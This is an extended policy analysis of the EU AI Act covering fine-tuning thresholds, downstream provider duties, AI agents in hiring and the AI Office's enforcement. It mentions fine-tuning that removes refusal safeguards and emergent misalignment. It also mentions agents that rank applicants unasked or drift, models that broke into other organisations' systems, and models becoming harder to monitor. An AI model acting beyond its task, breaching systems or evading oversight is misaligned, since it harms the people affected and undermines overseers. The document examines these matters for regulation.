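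In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg recommend this kind of comparison between a base model and a customised version. They propose that the laboratory test the model on general benchmarks and the firm test its product in the setting where people will use it. This division of work is sensible because the laboratory cannot anticipate every hiring process and the firm cannot repeat every general test.

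However, the firm cannot meet every requirement by testing the model. It cannot check whether the model's 15 trillion training tokens were representative, and it is unclear what "representative" would mean for recruitment in such a large collection of text. Schnurr suggests that suppliers describe their quality checks, bias corrections and known gaps. This would help the firm explain its choice of model, but the firm would still have to take much of the description on trust.

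Security information is also difficult to share. The laboratory may know which hidden instructions can manipulate its model, but a list of them would be useful to attackers. Schnurr proposes letting a trusted third party or an authority examine such information instead of the firm. The firm could arrange third-party review by contract. Review by an authority is harder to fit into Article 25, which requires the supplier to help the firm, not the authority.

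The model may change after the firm has finished its assessment. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) considers a hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. Whether the vendor needs a new conformity assessment depends largely on whether the change was foreseen in the original one. The vendor could plan for this by stating in its technical file which tests a replacement must pass and how much the results may change. The plan needs limits because allowing any future model would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

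Customers can change the tool too. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants, feeds it attendance and performance records to choose employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes would probably make the retailer the provider of the modified tool. The retailer's status is less clear if it only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings.

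When a customer takes over as provider in this way, the original provider normally has to help. Since the Omnibus, Article 25 has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. No such list applies when the software firm asks the laboratory for help with its own tool. Extending the list to written agreements with model suppliers would be a simple improvement.

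### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

The firm might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, such as past applications. Because this changes the model itself, the firm may take on the duties of a model provider as well as those for its product.

The Act does not say when this happens. In its guidelines on models, the European Commission (2025) says that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the company's training compute must exceed one third of the compute used for the original. The laboratory's model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is:

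3.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training a model of this size takes about 2.4 × 10¹² operations per token, by the formula of six operations per parameter per token. The hypothetical examples below assume that the firm trains on its data once.

| Change to the 400-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Compute in FLOP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each | 100 million | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | One 50,000th |
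| Training on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each to remove refusals | 5 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | One millionth |
| Training on a further 5 trillion tokens | 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | All of it |

Few companies would pay for the last of these just to adapt a model. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion at first, and more to meet it as companies use more compute for them. It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed figure would have treated developers differently depending on the size of the model they started with.

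The firm may not know how much compute the laboratory used. The European Commission includes computational resources in the file for authorities, but not in the information for downstream companies. If the firm cannot learn or estimate the figure, it must use one third of the threshold for the relevant class of model. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, little more than a quarter of the correct figure here. For a model without systemic risk, it is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The laboratory's 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the fallback would be about 63 times stricter than the real threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The firm would not need the fallback if the laboratory told it how much compute the model took.

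A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model without systemic risk has fairly light duties. It must document its changes, apply a copyright policy to the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the risks.

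That reasoning also applies to some very small modifications. The laboratory may have spent months training its model to refuse requests for help with pathogens. If the model's parameters are public, someone else might undo much of that training by training it further on a few thousand examples. The modified model would be more dangerous because it would answer requests that the original refused, even if it had gained no new knowledge.

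The Commission's main rule could cover this case, because removing refusals can significantly change systemic risk and the compute figure is only indicative. But in its FAQ, the Commission describes the exceptional circumstances "specifically" as those in which a modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A company that reads the FAQ will probably conclude that a modification using little compute is exempt, whatever its effect on the model.

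The Commission also dropped a second trigger from its consultation text. According to Hacker and Holweg, a company would have become a provider if its modification took the combined compute over 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total passes 10²⁵, but the addition is a sixth of the original compute, so the second company would not become a provider under the final compute criterion. The first company's training stayed below the 10²⁵ threshold. Restoring the second trigger would stop companies from avoiding the systemic-risk rules by dividing the training between them.

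### Adding an assessment of consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a second test. A company that modifies a model would carry out a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong and how badly. If the scan revealed a major new risk, the company would become a provider even if it had used almost no compute. The ordinary duties for models would apply if any relevant risk changed significantly, and the duties in Article 55 would apply only if systemic risk changed.

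They apply the test to *retrieval*, in which a model looks up documents before answering, without any change to its parameters. Retrieval from an ordinary company archive usually wouldn't matter, but retrieval from a nuclear oversight agency's files might. A system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, would matter if it included an instruction to produce hate speech. The compute threshold could not cover any of these cases because they don't involve training.

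Hacker and Holweg defend their test mainly by arguing that compute is a poor measure of how much a small change alters a model's behaviour. They cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which training on a small dataset causes unexpected harmful behaviour well beyond the subject of the data. They considered treating every fine-tuning as substantial until tests showed otherwise, but rejected this as too burdensome for small companies.

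Hacker and Holweg's own test also has drawbacks. Measuring compute gives a definite answer, while two honest companies could scan the same modification and disagree about whether its risk is "major". A less honest company would have a reason to scan less thoroughly. The legal basis is also uncertain, because Article 25 covers changes to high-risk systems, not models. Hacker and Holweg argue by analogy from Article 25 and a recital, and accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

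The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has examined a more direct method of comparing a model's capabilities or individual answers before and after a change. This would detect the removal of refusals if the test included dangerous requests. The Commission would still have to decide how much change makes a model count as new, and the Centre reports that such a threshold is hard to set.

The choice of test makes little difference for the CV tool, since the firm already has the high-risk duties for its product. It matters more for products outside the high-risk list, such as Hacker and Holweg's example of a car insurance chatbot, where training on skewed data could lead to discrimination. It matters most when someone releases a modified model with no particular product in mind.

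### The link to product liability

Becoming a provider may also affect who pays for damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, expressly covers software and AI. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer, but is not liable for defects in parts they did not change.

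The directive refers to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial modification". Hacker and Holweg conclude that the AI Act's definition should apply, so that a new provider under the Act would also be a new manufacturer under the directive. This would spare companies two different tests for the same change, but any weakness in the Act's test would carry over into liability law. If courts adopted the one-third threshold, a company that removed a model's safeguards using little compute might not count as the manufacturer of the modified model. It could still be liable for its own product or under national law.

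The directive would not help a rejected applicant in any case, because it covers death and injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of their data, but not discrimination. Hacker and Holweg point out that discrimination claims fall under national law, where liability does not require fault.

They again suggest comparing the base model with the modified one to divide responsibility between companies. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the company that modified it should pay. If the base model produces it too, the base model's provider should pay. Both may be liable if the modification made an existing problem worse. A court would need access to the same version of the base model, which may be difficult to get years after the provider has retired it.

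### When an assistant is itself high-risk

Instead of the CV tool, the insurance company could let its recruiters use a general-purpose AI assistant sold for all kinds of office work. The assistant's maker may never have mentioned recruitment. Since classification depends on intended purpose, the maker might assume the high-risk rules do not apply.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if the maker presents an assistant as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A maker that wrote "not for recruitment" in its terms but promoted the assistant for recruitment on its website would therefore still have a high-risk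 system.

The draft guidelines are not binding, and companies could propose changes until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

The Commission has good reason to look beyond the terms of service, because a company that sells an assistant "for every department" earns money from personnel departments too. But the draft fits poorly with the Act's definitions. The Act distinguishes a product's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse, while the Commission makes foreseeability part of the test for purpose. An assistant whose maker excluded nothing might have to meet the requirements for recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and many other uses at once, so most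 makers will probably exclude all of them.

If the maker excludes recruitment clearly and consistently, responsibility can pass to the insurance company. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its new provider. Hacker and Holweg argue that a personnel department does this as soon as it uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if someone checks the results by hand. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft, too, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

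Other uses are less clear. Schnurr describes recruiters who rank candidates themselves but ask an assistant to summarise CVs or compare applicants' skills, and university teachers who use one to draft exam questions and sample answers. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Requiring a conformity assessment because a teacher asked for a sample answer seems excessive, but a table comparing named applicants is much closer to evaluating candidates, which is on the Act's list.

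If the assistant's original maker clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it has no duty to help a new provider. The insurance company, if it did become the provider, would then have to assess a product it did not build, without the documents. Its best course would be to stop its recruiters from using the assistant this way, which is probably what the legislators would want.

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, by the compliance professionals Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), describes a company that sells a chatbot platform built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company excluded high-risk uses in its usage policy and restricted them by technical means. The technical restrictions are much better evidence of intended purpose than a contract clause, which a customer can ignore. The company also struggled to ensure that OpenAI would deliver the documentation it wanted.

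### AI agents

Agents are harder to classify because they choose some of their own steps. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act has no legal category for agents. Most agents have a similar technical design, but their legal treatment depends on the field they work in, what they do and whose rights they affect. An agent that processes invoices, for example, becomes high-risk if it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

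Suppose the insurance company tells a general-purpose agent to "fill the vacancy in the claims department" and gives it access to the personnel system. The agent might draft an advertisement and arrange interviews. It might also rank the applicants without being asked. Schnurr argues that the rule on changing a system's purpose fits such cases poorly, because it assumes that someone deliberately chose the new use.

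The insurance company should probably bear responsibility, since it set the goal and opened the personnel system. Responsibility is less clear if the agent's maker advertised it as able to handle any office task. The Commission's draft would treat several agents as one system if they work together for a high-risk purpose, so a company could not escape the rules by dividing the ranking into harmless-looking steps. But the high-risk purpose must still be intended.

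An agent may use outside services that its maker never chose, such as a search engine or a website that compares qualifications from different countries. An error on that website could lead the agent to mark down every applicant from one country. Article 25 requires a written agreement with suppliers of services used in a high-risk system, but the website's owner may not know that the agent exists. Schnurr concludes that such agreements appear infeasible when the connection arises only as the agent runs.

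The software firm could avoid much of this problem by giving its agent a fixed list of services and blocking all others. Nannini and colleagues recommend that limits on an agent's access be set outside the language model. Ordinary software would then refuse a forbidden request regardless of what the model produced. This makes the agent less flexible, but it gives the firm a definite set of actions to assess before the sale.

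Even an agent with fixed tools can change its behaviour. Suppose it remembers recruiters' corrections, and those recruiters tend to favour graduates of two universities. After some months it ranks those graduates higher. The firm could check that such learning stays within the changes it assessed before the sale by rerunning its 2,000 pairs of CVs every month, along with a similar test for universities. It could suspend the agent if the results moved outside the limits in the technical file.

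Such tests would not detect a bias that nobody had thought to measure, or explain why the behaviour changed. Nannini and colleagues regard untraceable drift as incompatible with the high-risk requirements, so the firm would need a record of what the agent remembered and when. Regularly deleting the memory would be simpler, but it would remove one of the agent's selling points.

Companies have had to work out much of this themselves. As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues had found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents. Endal and colleagues describe Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets financial firms build agents. After taking legal advice, it classed itself for most clients as a distributor, meaning a company that only makes another company's product available. It does not alter the language models, and it excludes high-risk uses. But it adds its own instructions, document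 retrieval and database functions, and building a model into a system normally makes a company a downstream provider. The classification therefore looks doubtful, and a customer that relied on it could find that no company accepted the provider's duties.

### Whether responsibility reaches someone able to act

The case for the present arrangement is that the Act almost always makes somebody responsible for a high-risk product. The software firm cannot excuse a discriminatory ranking by saying it bought the model, because it can test the finished tool. Teichmann proposes dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, and by those criteria it is also reasonable to hold the firm responsible for most failures in hiring.

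Contracts can also adapt to situations that legislators did not foresee. A bank may need detailed security information, while a hiring firm needs tests of how the model treats applicants' names and ages. If a laboratory refuses to provide these, the customer can buy from a competitor, at least while several good models are available. A detailed legal list of what laboratories must provide could soon be out of date and might discourage them from supplying makers of high-risk products.

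Critics argue that the Act can make a company responsible without giving it the means to meet that responsibility. The company must investigate a serious incident, but Schnurr notes that the article on incidents does not require its suppliers to cooperate, so it has to rely on its written agreement with them. Meyers and colleagues observed in their paper for CERRE (2025) that a laboratory whose model has no systemic risk has no comparable duty to monitor the model after release.

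Companies can also each follow the rules and still leave a risk that none of them is responsible for. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's maker releases an update that it planned and assessed in advance. The update makes the estimates more accurate, and neither maker has substantially modified its own product. But the second system's maker tested it on the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse.

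The arrangement works reasonably well for the CV tool, provided the firm can get test results and warnings from the laboratory. It works less well for the hospital, for agents that use outside services, and for models whose safeguards someone has removed. For the hospital and the agents, the Act identifies providers but does not ensure that they get enough information about each other's products. When someone has removed a model's safeguards, the Commission's compute criterion may leave nobody with a provider's duties for the modification.

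### Trials before December 2027

In its draft on high-risk systems, the European Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. These could settle whether a recruiter's comparison table makes an employer a provider, and who is responsible when an agent takes on a high-risk task without being asked. The notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists planned guidance on substantial modification, which could cover replacing one model with another.

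A trial could show whether firms will get the information they need, which guidelines cannot do. The AI Office could ask several small firms to prepare complete technical files for hiring tools built on different laboratories' models, and record every question a laboratory refused or failed to answer. If the firms could finish their files with the standard documents and a short agreement, the present rules would be adequate. If they all lacked the same test results, the AI Office could write its model contract terms to require laboratories to share those results, and legislators could make sharing them compulsory if laboratories still refused.

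Researchers could also test the one-third threshold by fine-tuning the same models with different amounts of compute and measuring how much their behaviour changes, including how often they help with dangerous requests. If large changes in risk were common far below one third, the Commission would have good reason to add a test of consequences or behaviour. It could do this by revising its guidelines, without an amendment to the Act.

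The most useful evidence about agents would be monthly test results and logs from a year or more of real use. If providers could keep their agents within limits set before the sale, the existing rules on planned changes would probably be enough. If agents regularly exceeded those limits and nobody could explain why, providers would have to restrict them much more tightly or keep them out of high-risk work.

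## Who enforces the two halves and what they have done

A job applicant who suspects that a CV-screening tool marks down older people may want an authority to investigate. The responsible authority depends partly on who made the language model inside the tool, which the applicant will rarely know.

### Who supervises what

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, including the software firm's CV tool.

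The original Act already gave the AI Office powers over a system whose provider had also made the model, such as a laboratory's own chatbot. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council made the AI Office the only supervisor of these systems and extended its supervision to two other kinds. The first is systems whose maker belongs to the same group of companies as the model's maker. The second is systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

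Some systems stay with national authorities even when one company makes both the system and the model:

- systems related to products in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts;
- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide;
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

Legislators made these exceptions mainly because specialised supervisors already exist. A medical devices authority, for example, knows more about X-ray software than the AI Office does, no matter who trained the model inside it.

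| Product | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| The laboratory's 400-billion-parameter model | The AI Office |
| The software firm's CV tool, built on that model | A national authority |
| A CV tool that the laboratory builds on its own model | The AI Office |
| The software firm's CV tool, built into a very large job platform | The AI Office |
| X-ray software that the laboratory builds on its own model | A national authority |
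| An AI system that an EU institution uses | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

It makes sense for one authority to examine both the laboratory's model and its chatbot, since either could be the cause of a fault. But under the new division of supervision, two competing CV tools that are almost identical and carry the same risks can have different regulators because one company trained its own model and the other licensed one. If the laboratory bought the software firm, supervision of the firm's tool would move to Brussels even if the tool stayed the same.

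In all these cases, the insurance company that uses the tool stays under national supervision. If it bought the laboratory's CV tool and older applicants did badly, the AI Office would examine the laboratory, and a national authority would examine how the insurance company had set up the tool.

A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the AI Office to act. The authority has to name the provider, describe the facts and explain its suspicion. The AI Office must reply without undue delay, and within four months at most, to say whether it will use its powers. Four months is a long time for a tool that ranks applicants every day.

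The AI Office also has a role before some systems are sold. If the laboratory builds a face recognition system on its own model and the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment, which a notified body will carry out on its behalf. Product law usually separates the body that certifies a product from the authority that polices it. Here the Commission will be responsible for both, which could make it reluctant to admit that an assessment missed something.

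Member states have been late in naming their authorities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reminds them to designate authorities and fund them properly, but doesn't say how many have done so. The delay matters less for the supervision of CV tools, where the main duties start in December 2027, than for the bans and most of the disclosure duties, which authorities can already enforce. In a country with no authority, a small firm could sell a chatbot that poses as a human, and nobody there would be responsible under the Act for stopping it.

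### From a question to a recall

The AI Office's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can request information and documents, access models to evaluate them, issue orders to correct problems or reduce risks, and impose fines.

The mildest enforcement measure is a request for information. For example, the AI Office might ask a laboratory how it keeps its models inside their test environments. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and that a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

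If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission can demand the same access as the laboratory's employees, and more if necessary. This can include the source code, the model's parameters, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during a test.

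The Commission can require the laboratory to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so that the laboratory can't read the test questions and train its next model to answer them well. These rules are a large change from May 2026, when the Commission had met Anthropic several times without getting access to Mythos.

The Commission can have outside experts do the testing. It may pick them from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel, and it must consider whether they had a contract with the laboratory or another provider in the previous twelve months. This precaution is sensible, but it may exclude some of the best candidates, because few people have tested the most advanced models and many of them did so by arrangement with the companies that made the models.

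If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the laboratory to reduce the risk, perhaps by adding filters or limiting who can use the model. It can also restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model.

Recalls come from product law and work differently for models. The maker of a faulty toy has to retrieve thousands of toys from families. A laboratory that runs its model on its own computers can switch it off in minutes, but the software firm's CV tool and every other product that depends on the model would stop working too. A recall works even less well for a model whose parameters are public. The Commission will therefore probably use recalls very rarely, and a company whose model supports thousands of European businesses may not fully believe the threat. Limiting one dangerous function, or the customers who can use it, would often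 be more practical.

If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law. The Act lets the Commission restrict a model's sale but does not mention doing so on a preliminary finding. A company might argue in court that a regulation about procedure cannot add such a power.

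### Fines and the right to reply

The Commission can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €40 million, it is €15 million, more than a third of its turnover.

The rules for systems are more lenient towards small companies, whose maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. If the start-up broke the high-risk rules instead, its maximum would be €1.2 million. The Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, but only for fines concerning systems. The Commission would probably fine a start-up much less than the maximum, since penalties must be proportionate.

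Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can then see the Commission's file. Where documents contain other companies' secrets, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read them in full, and they may not share the contents with their client. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and any step it takes in the investigation interrupts that period.

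A company that builds products on somebody else's model has a small role in this procedure. If the laboratory refused to give the software firm the documents it owes, the firm could report this through a special channel at the AI Office. If the Commission opened proceedings because of the complaint, it would have to hear the firm before closing them. The rejected applicant, like anyone else, could complain to the AI Office about a system the Office supervises, but the public complaint tool does not cover models. People who work for model providers can report violations through a separate whistleblower tool.

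### Product inspectors and competition officials

The AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. It can demand documents, order corrections, have a product taken off the market, and make a company that broke the rules pay for the investigation.

The Omnibus adds powers more like those the Commission's competition officials use to investigate cartels. AI Office staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its employees and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive but may not decide whether it is necessary. A company can also offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding in return for closing the case.

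The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover to make it cooperate. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, could owe up to €500,000 for each day it refused to admit inspectors.

| | Models | Systems under the AI Office's supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Requests for information | Voluntary requests or binding decisions |
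| Technical checks | Access to the model, including its code and parameters | Access to the system and explanations of it |
| Searches of offices | No express power | Yes, on premises in the EU |
| Commitments | The Commission can make them binding | The AI Office can make them binding |
| Removal from the market | Yes | Yes |

The lack of a search power for models is odd, since models are supposed to carry the greater risks. The Omnibus placed the inspection power among the rules for systems and did not change the Act's chapter on model supervision. The gap may matter less than it seems. A company that makes an advanced model usually sells a chatbot based on it, and the AI Office can inspect the company when it suspects a breach involving the chatbot. The Omnibus lets the AI Office use what it finds for any purpose of the AI Act, which apparently includes enforcing the duties for models.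 But most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters and much of their research in the United States, where EU inspectors cannot enter their premises.

The AI Office's day-to-day work on models is closer to bank supervision. A bank supervisor reads regular reports, asks follow-up questions and talks to the bank long before it considers a penalty. Laboratories that follow the Code similarly send the AI Office frameworks and Model Reports. Unlike a bank, which needs a licence before it opens, a laboratory needs no permission to release a model.

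### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the EU authorities, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading.

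Accounts of who received which questions differ slightly. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions on safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv, which interviewed Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow copyright rules, while the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's version is probably more accurate, because it fits Mätzler's report that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, and because the Commission would have little reason to ask a small developer about duties that don't apply to it.

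Virkkunen said the Commission had put the copyright questions to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier reported that many of the published summaries contained little detail.

The safety questions covered how laboratories protect their models and buildings to stop people or an AI system from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Code covers most of this, and its signatories already have to describe much of it in their reports. The Commission may therefore have sent the requests partly to check those reports and partly to get the same information from companies that never signed.

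Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Whether a company received a request therefore does not necessarily show whether the AI Office had concerns about it. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

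The AI Office paid closer attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews calls this an investigation, which is fair in the everyday sense but does not mean the Commission had opened the formal proceedings that can end in a fine.

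By late November, the Commission had sent the two companies further questions. Uuk, summarising a report in Rapporteur, writes that it asked how they had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices after the incidents. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters beyond the summer's incidents because, if developers can no longer follow what their models are doing, some of the safeguards in their Model Reports may be weaker than described.

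The public record up to that point consists mostly of questions. Campaigners were still calling for evaluations and fines in their November letter, which suggests that the Commission had not yet done either. The Commission could also be conducting an evaluation in private, since it has reasons not to announce one before it is finished.

### The scientific panel

The Commission's panel of 60 experts gives the AI Office technical knowledge it may lack and a source of warnings independent of the companies. Most members work at universities. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and no country may have more than three members, according to the European Commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

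The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the members must approve an alert, which must identify the provider and give the facts and reasons. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model, demand measures or designate the model as a systemic risk. One third of the members can also authorise a request for information through a rapporteur, the member in charge of the matter.

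These thresholds are low enough for the panel to act before all its members agree, which is useful when the evidence is incomplete. But an alert does not force the Commission to act. If the panel warned of a small model with unusual hacking capabilities, the AI Office would still have to find staff to test it.

The scientific panel first met in person on 23 November, after its special meeting in October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A panel that meets so rarely can advise on methods and spot new dangers, but it cannot supervise individual companies.

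The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. He was still on the panel's published list in early November. The two roles may be compatible, since the panel's independence is mainly from AI companies, but outside advice is worth more when the adviser does not also work for the office that receives it.

### Forty people for safety

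In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, takes these figures from Virkkunen's reply to a question from Polish MEP Piotr Müller. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos, also provides support.

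Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU had introduced a new team to control AI companies. The AI Office already existed, so the June figures remain the best guide to its size at the start of enforcement.

Neither Virkkunen's reply nor the Omnibus gives a staffing target, so it is hard to judge whether 40 people are enough. The legislators only required "adequate resources", including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, and left funding to the EU's normal budget procedure.

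A rough calculation gives some idea of the need. Suppose the AI Office wanted to test ten new models a year for the Code's four specified risks. If each test took five people 20 working days, the total would be:

10 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 4,000 working days

At about 220 working days a year, that is the work of about 18 people, nearly half of the safety unit. The others would have to read frameworks and Model Reports, follow up incidents and prepare legal cases. This seems possible but tight. The assumptions are also optimistic, since a good test of biological risk may need specialists the unit doesn't have. Outside experts could do some of the work, but AI Office staff would have to choose them and judge their results.

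The Omnibus has also added to the AI Office's work since Virkkunen gave her figures. The office is now the sole supervisor of the laboratories' own chatbots and of AI in the largest platforms, and from December 2027 it will have to supervise the high-risk systems among them. Unless it hires more people, staff who now work on systemic risk may have to spend their time on chatbot labels and recruitment tools.

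### Whether enforcement is too slow

Uuk reports that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, including from an ally of its president, Ursula von der Leyen. The MEP Brando Benifei had made a similar complaint. The signatories of November's civil society letter were also worried that the EU could not verify companies' claims.

The Commission describes its record very differently. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as adding that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

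"Fully enforced" was an exaggeration. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, and a list of available powers is little evidence of how often anyone uses them. The Commission's timetable is a better argument in its favor. It sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began, and it needs solid evidence because companies can challenge its decisions in court. If the Court of Justice annulled the first fine because the Commission had rushed the case, other companies would take the next one less seriously.

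The critics are right that speed matters more here than in most product cases. A laboratory may replace its leading model within months, so a two-year case could end with an order about a model that nobody uses. Four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. The companies may be mostly to blame, but the AI Office did not yet have a basic fact it needed to judge the risk.

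On the evidence so far, the pace of the requests was reasonable and verification is the weak point. The Commission has had the legal power to test models since August. One thorough evaluation of a leading model would answer the critics better than another warning about recalls, because it would show that the AI Office can check for itself whether a Model Report is correct.

### Chatbots under two laws

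Some AI products also come under the Digital Services Act. That law places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services and pay for independent audits.

ChatGPT illustrates how the AI Act and the Digital Services Act fit together. OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models, so the AI Office supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act whether or not it is designated as a very large search engine. Designation adds the duties of the Digital Services Act. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the risk assessment, safeguards and audits under that law are then the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

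The Digital Services Act and the AI Act use "systemic risk" differently. Under the Digital Services Act, it includes harm to elections, children or fundamental rights from the way people use a service. If a very popular chatbot gave millions of voters the wrong date for an election, that could be a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act because of the chatbot's reach. It would probably not be one under the AI Act, since a much weaker model can make the same mistake. A model that helps one expert make a pathogen is a central concern of the AI Act but fits poorly into a law about online services. A chatbot provider therefore cannot just reuse one risk assessment for both laws.

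The overlap could still save work. Under a recital of the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties through risk management under the Digital Services Act. The presumption does not hold if significant risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover. The most advanced models are fairly likely to pose such risks, so the AI Office should be cautious about relying on the presumption.

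The Commission has teams enforcing both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, but the Omnibus recitals state that officials may use information from one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If an audit of a chatbot under the Digital Services Act revealed a weakness in the underlying model, the AI Office might have to request the same information again under its own powers. The rule protects companies from handing over documents for one purpose and facing a case about another, but it also lets a company under investigation decide whether one team may use the other's evidence.

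If the Commission has already fined a provider under one law, officials must take that fine into account when penalizing the same conduct under the other, so that the total stays proportionate.

### What would show that enforcement works

The number of fines will be a poor measure of enforcement. If there are none after two years, the companies may have complied or the AI Office may have done nothing.

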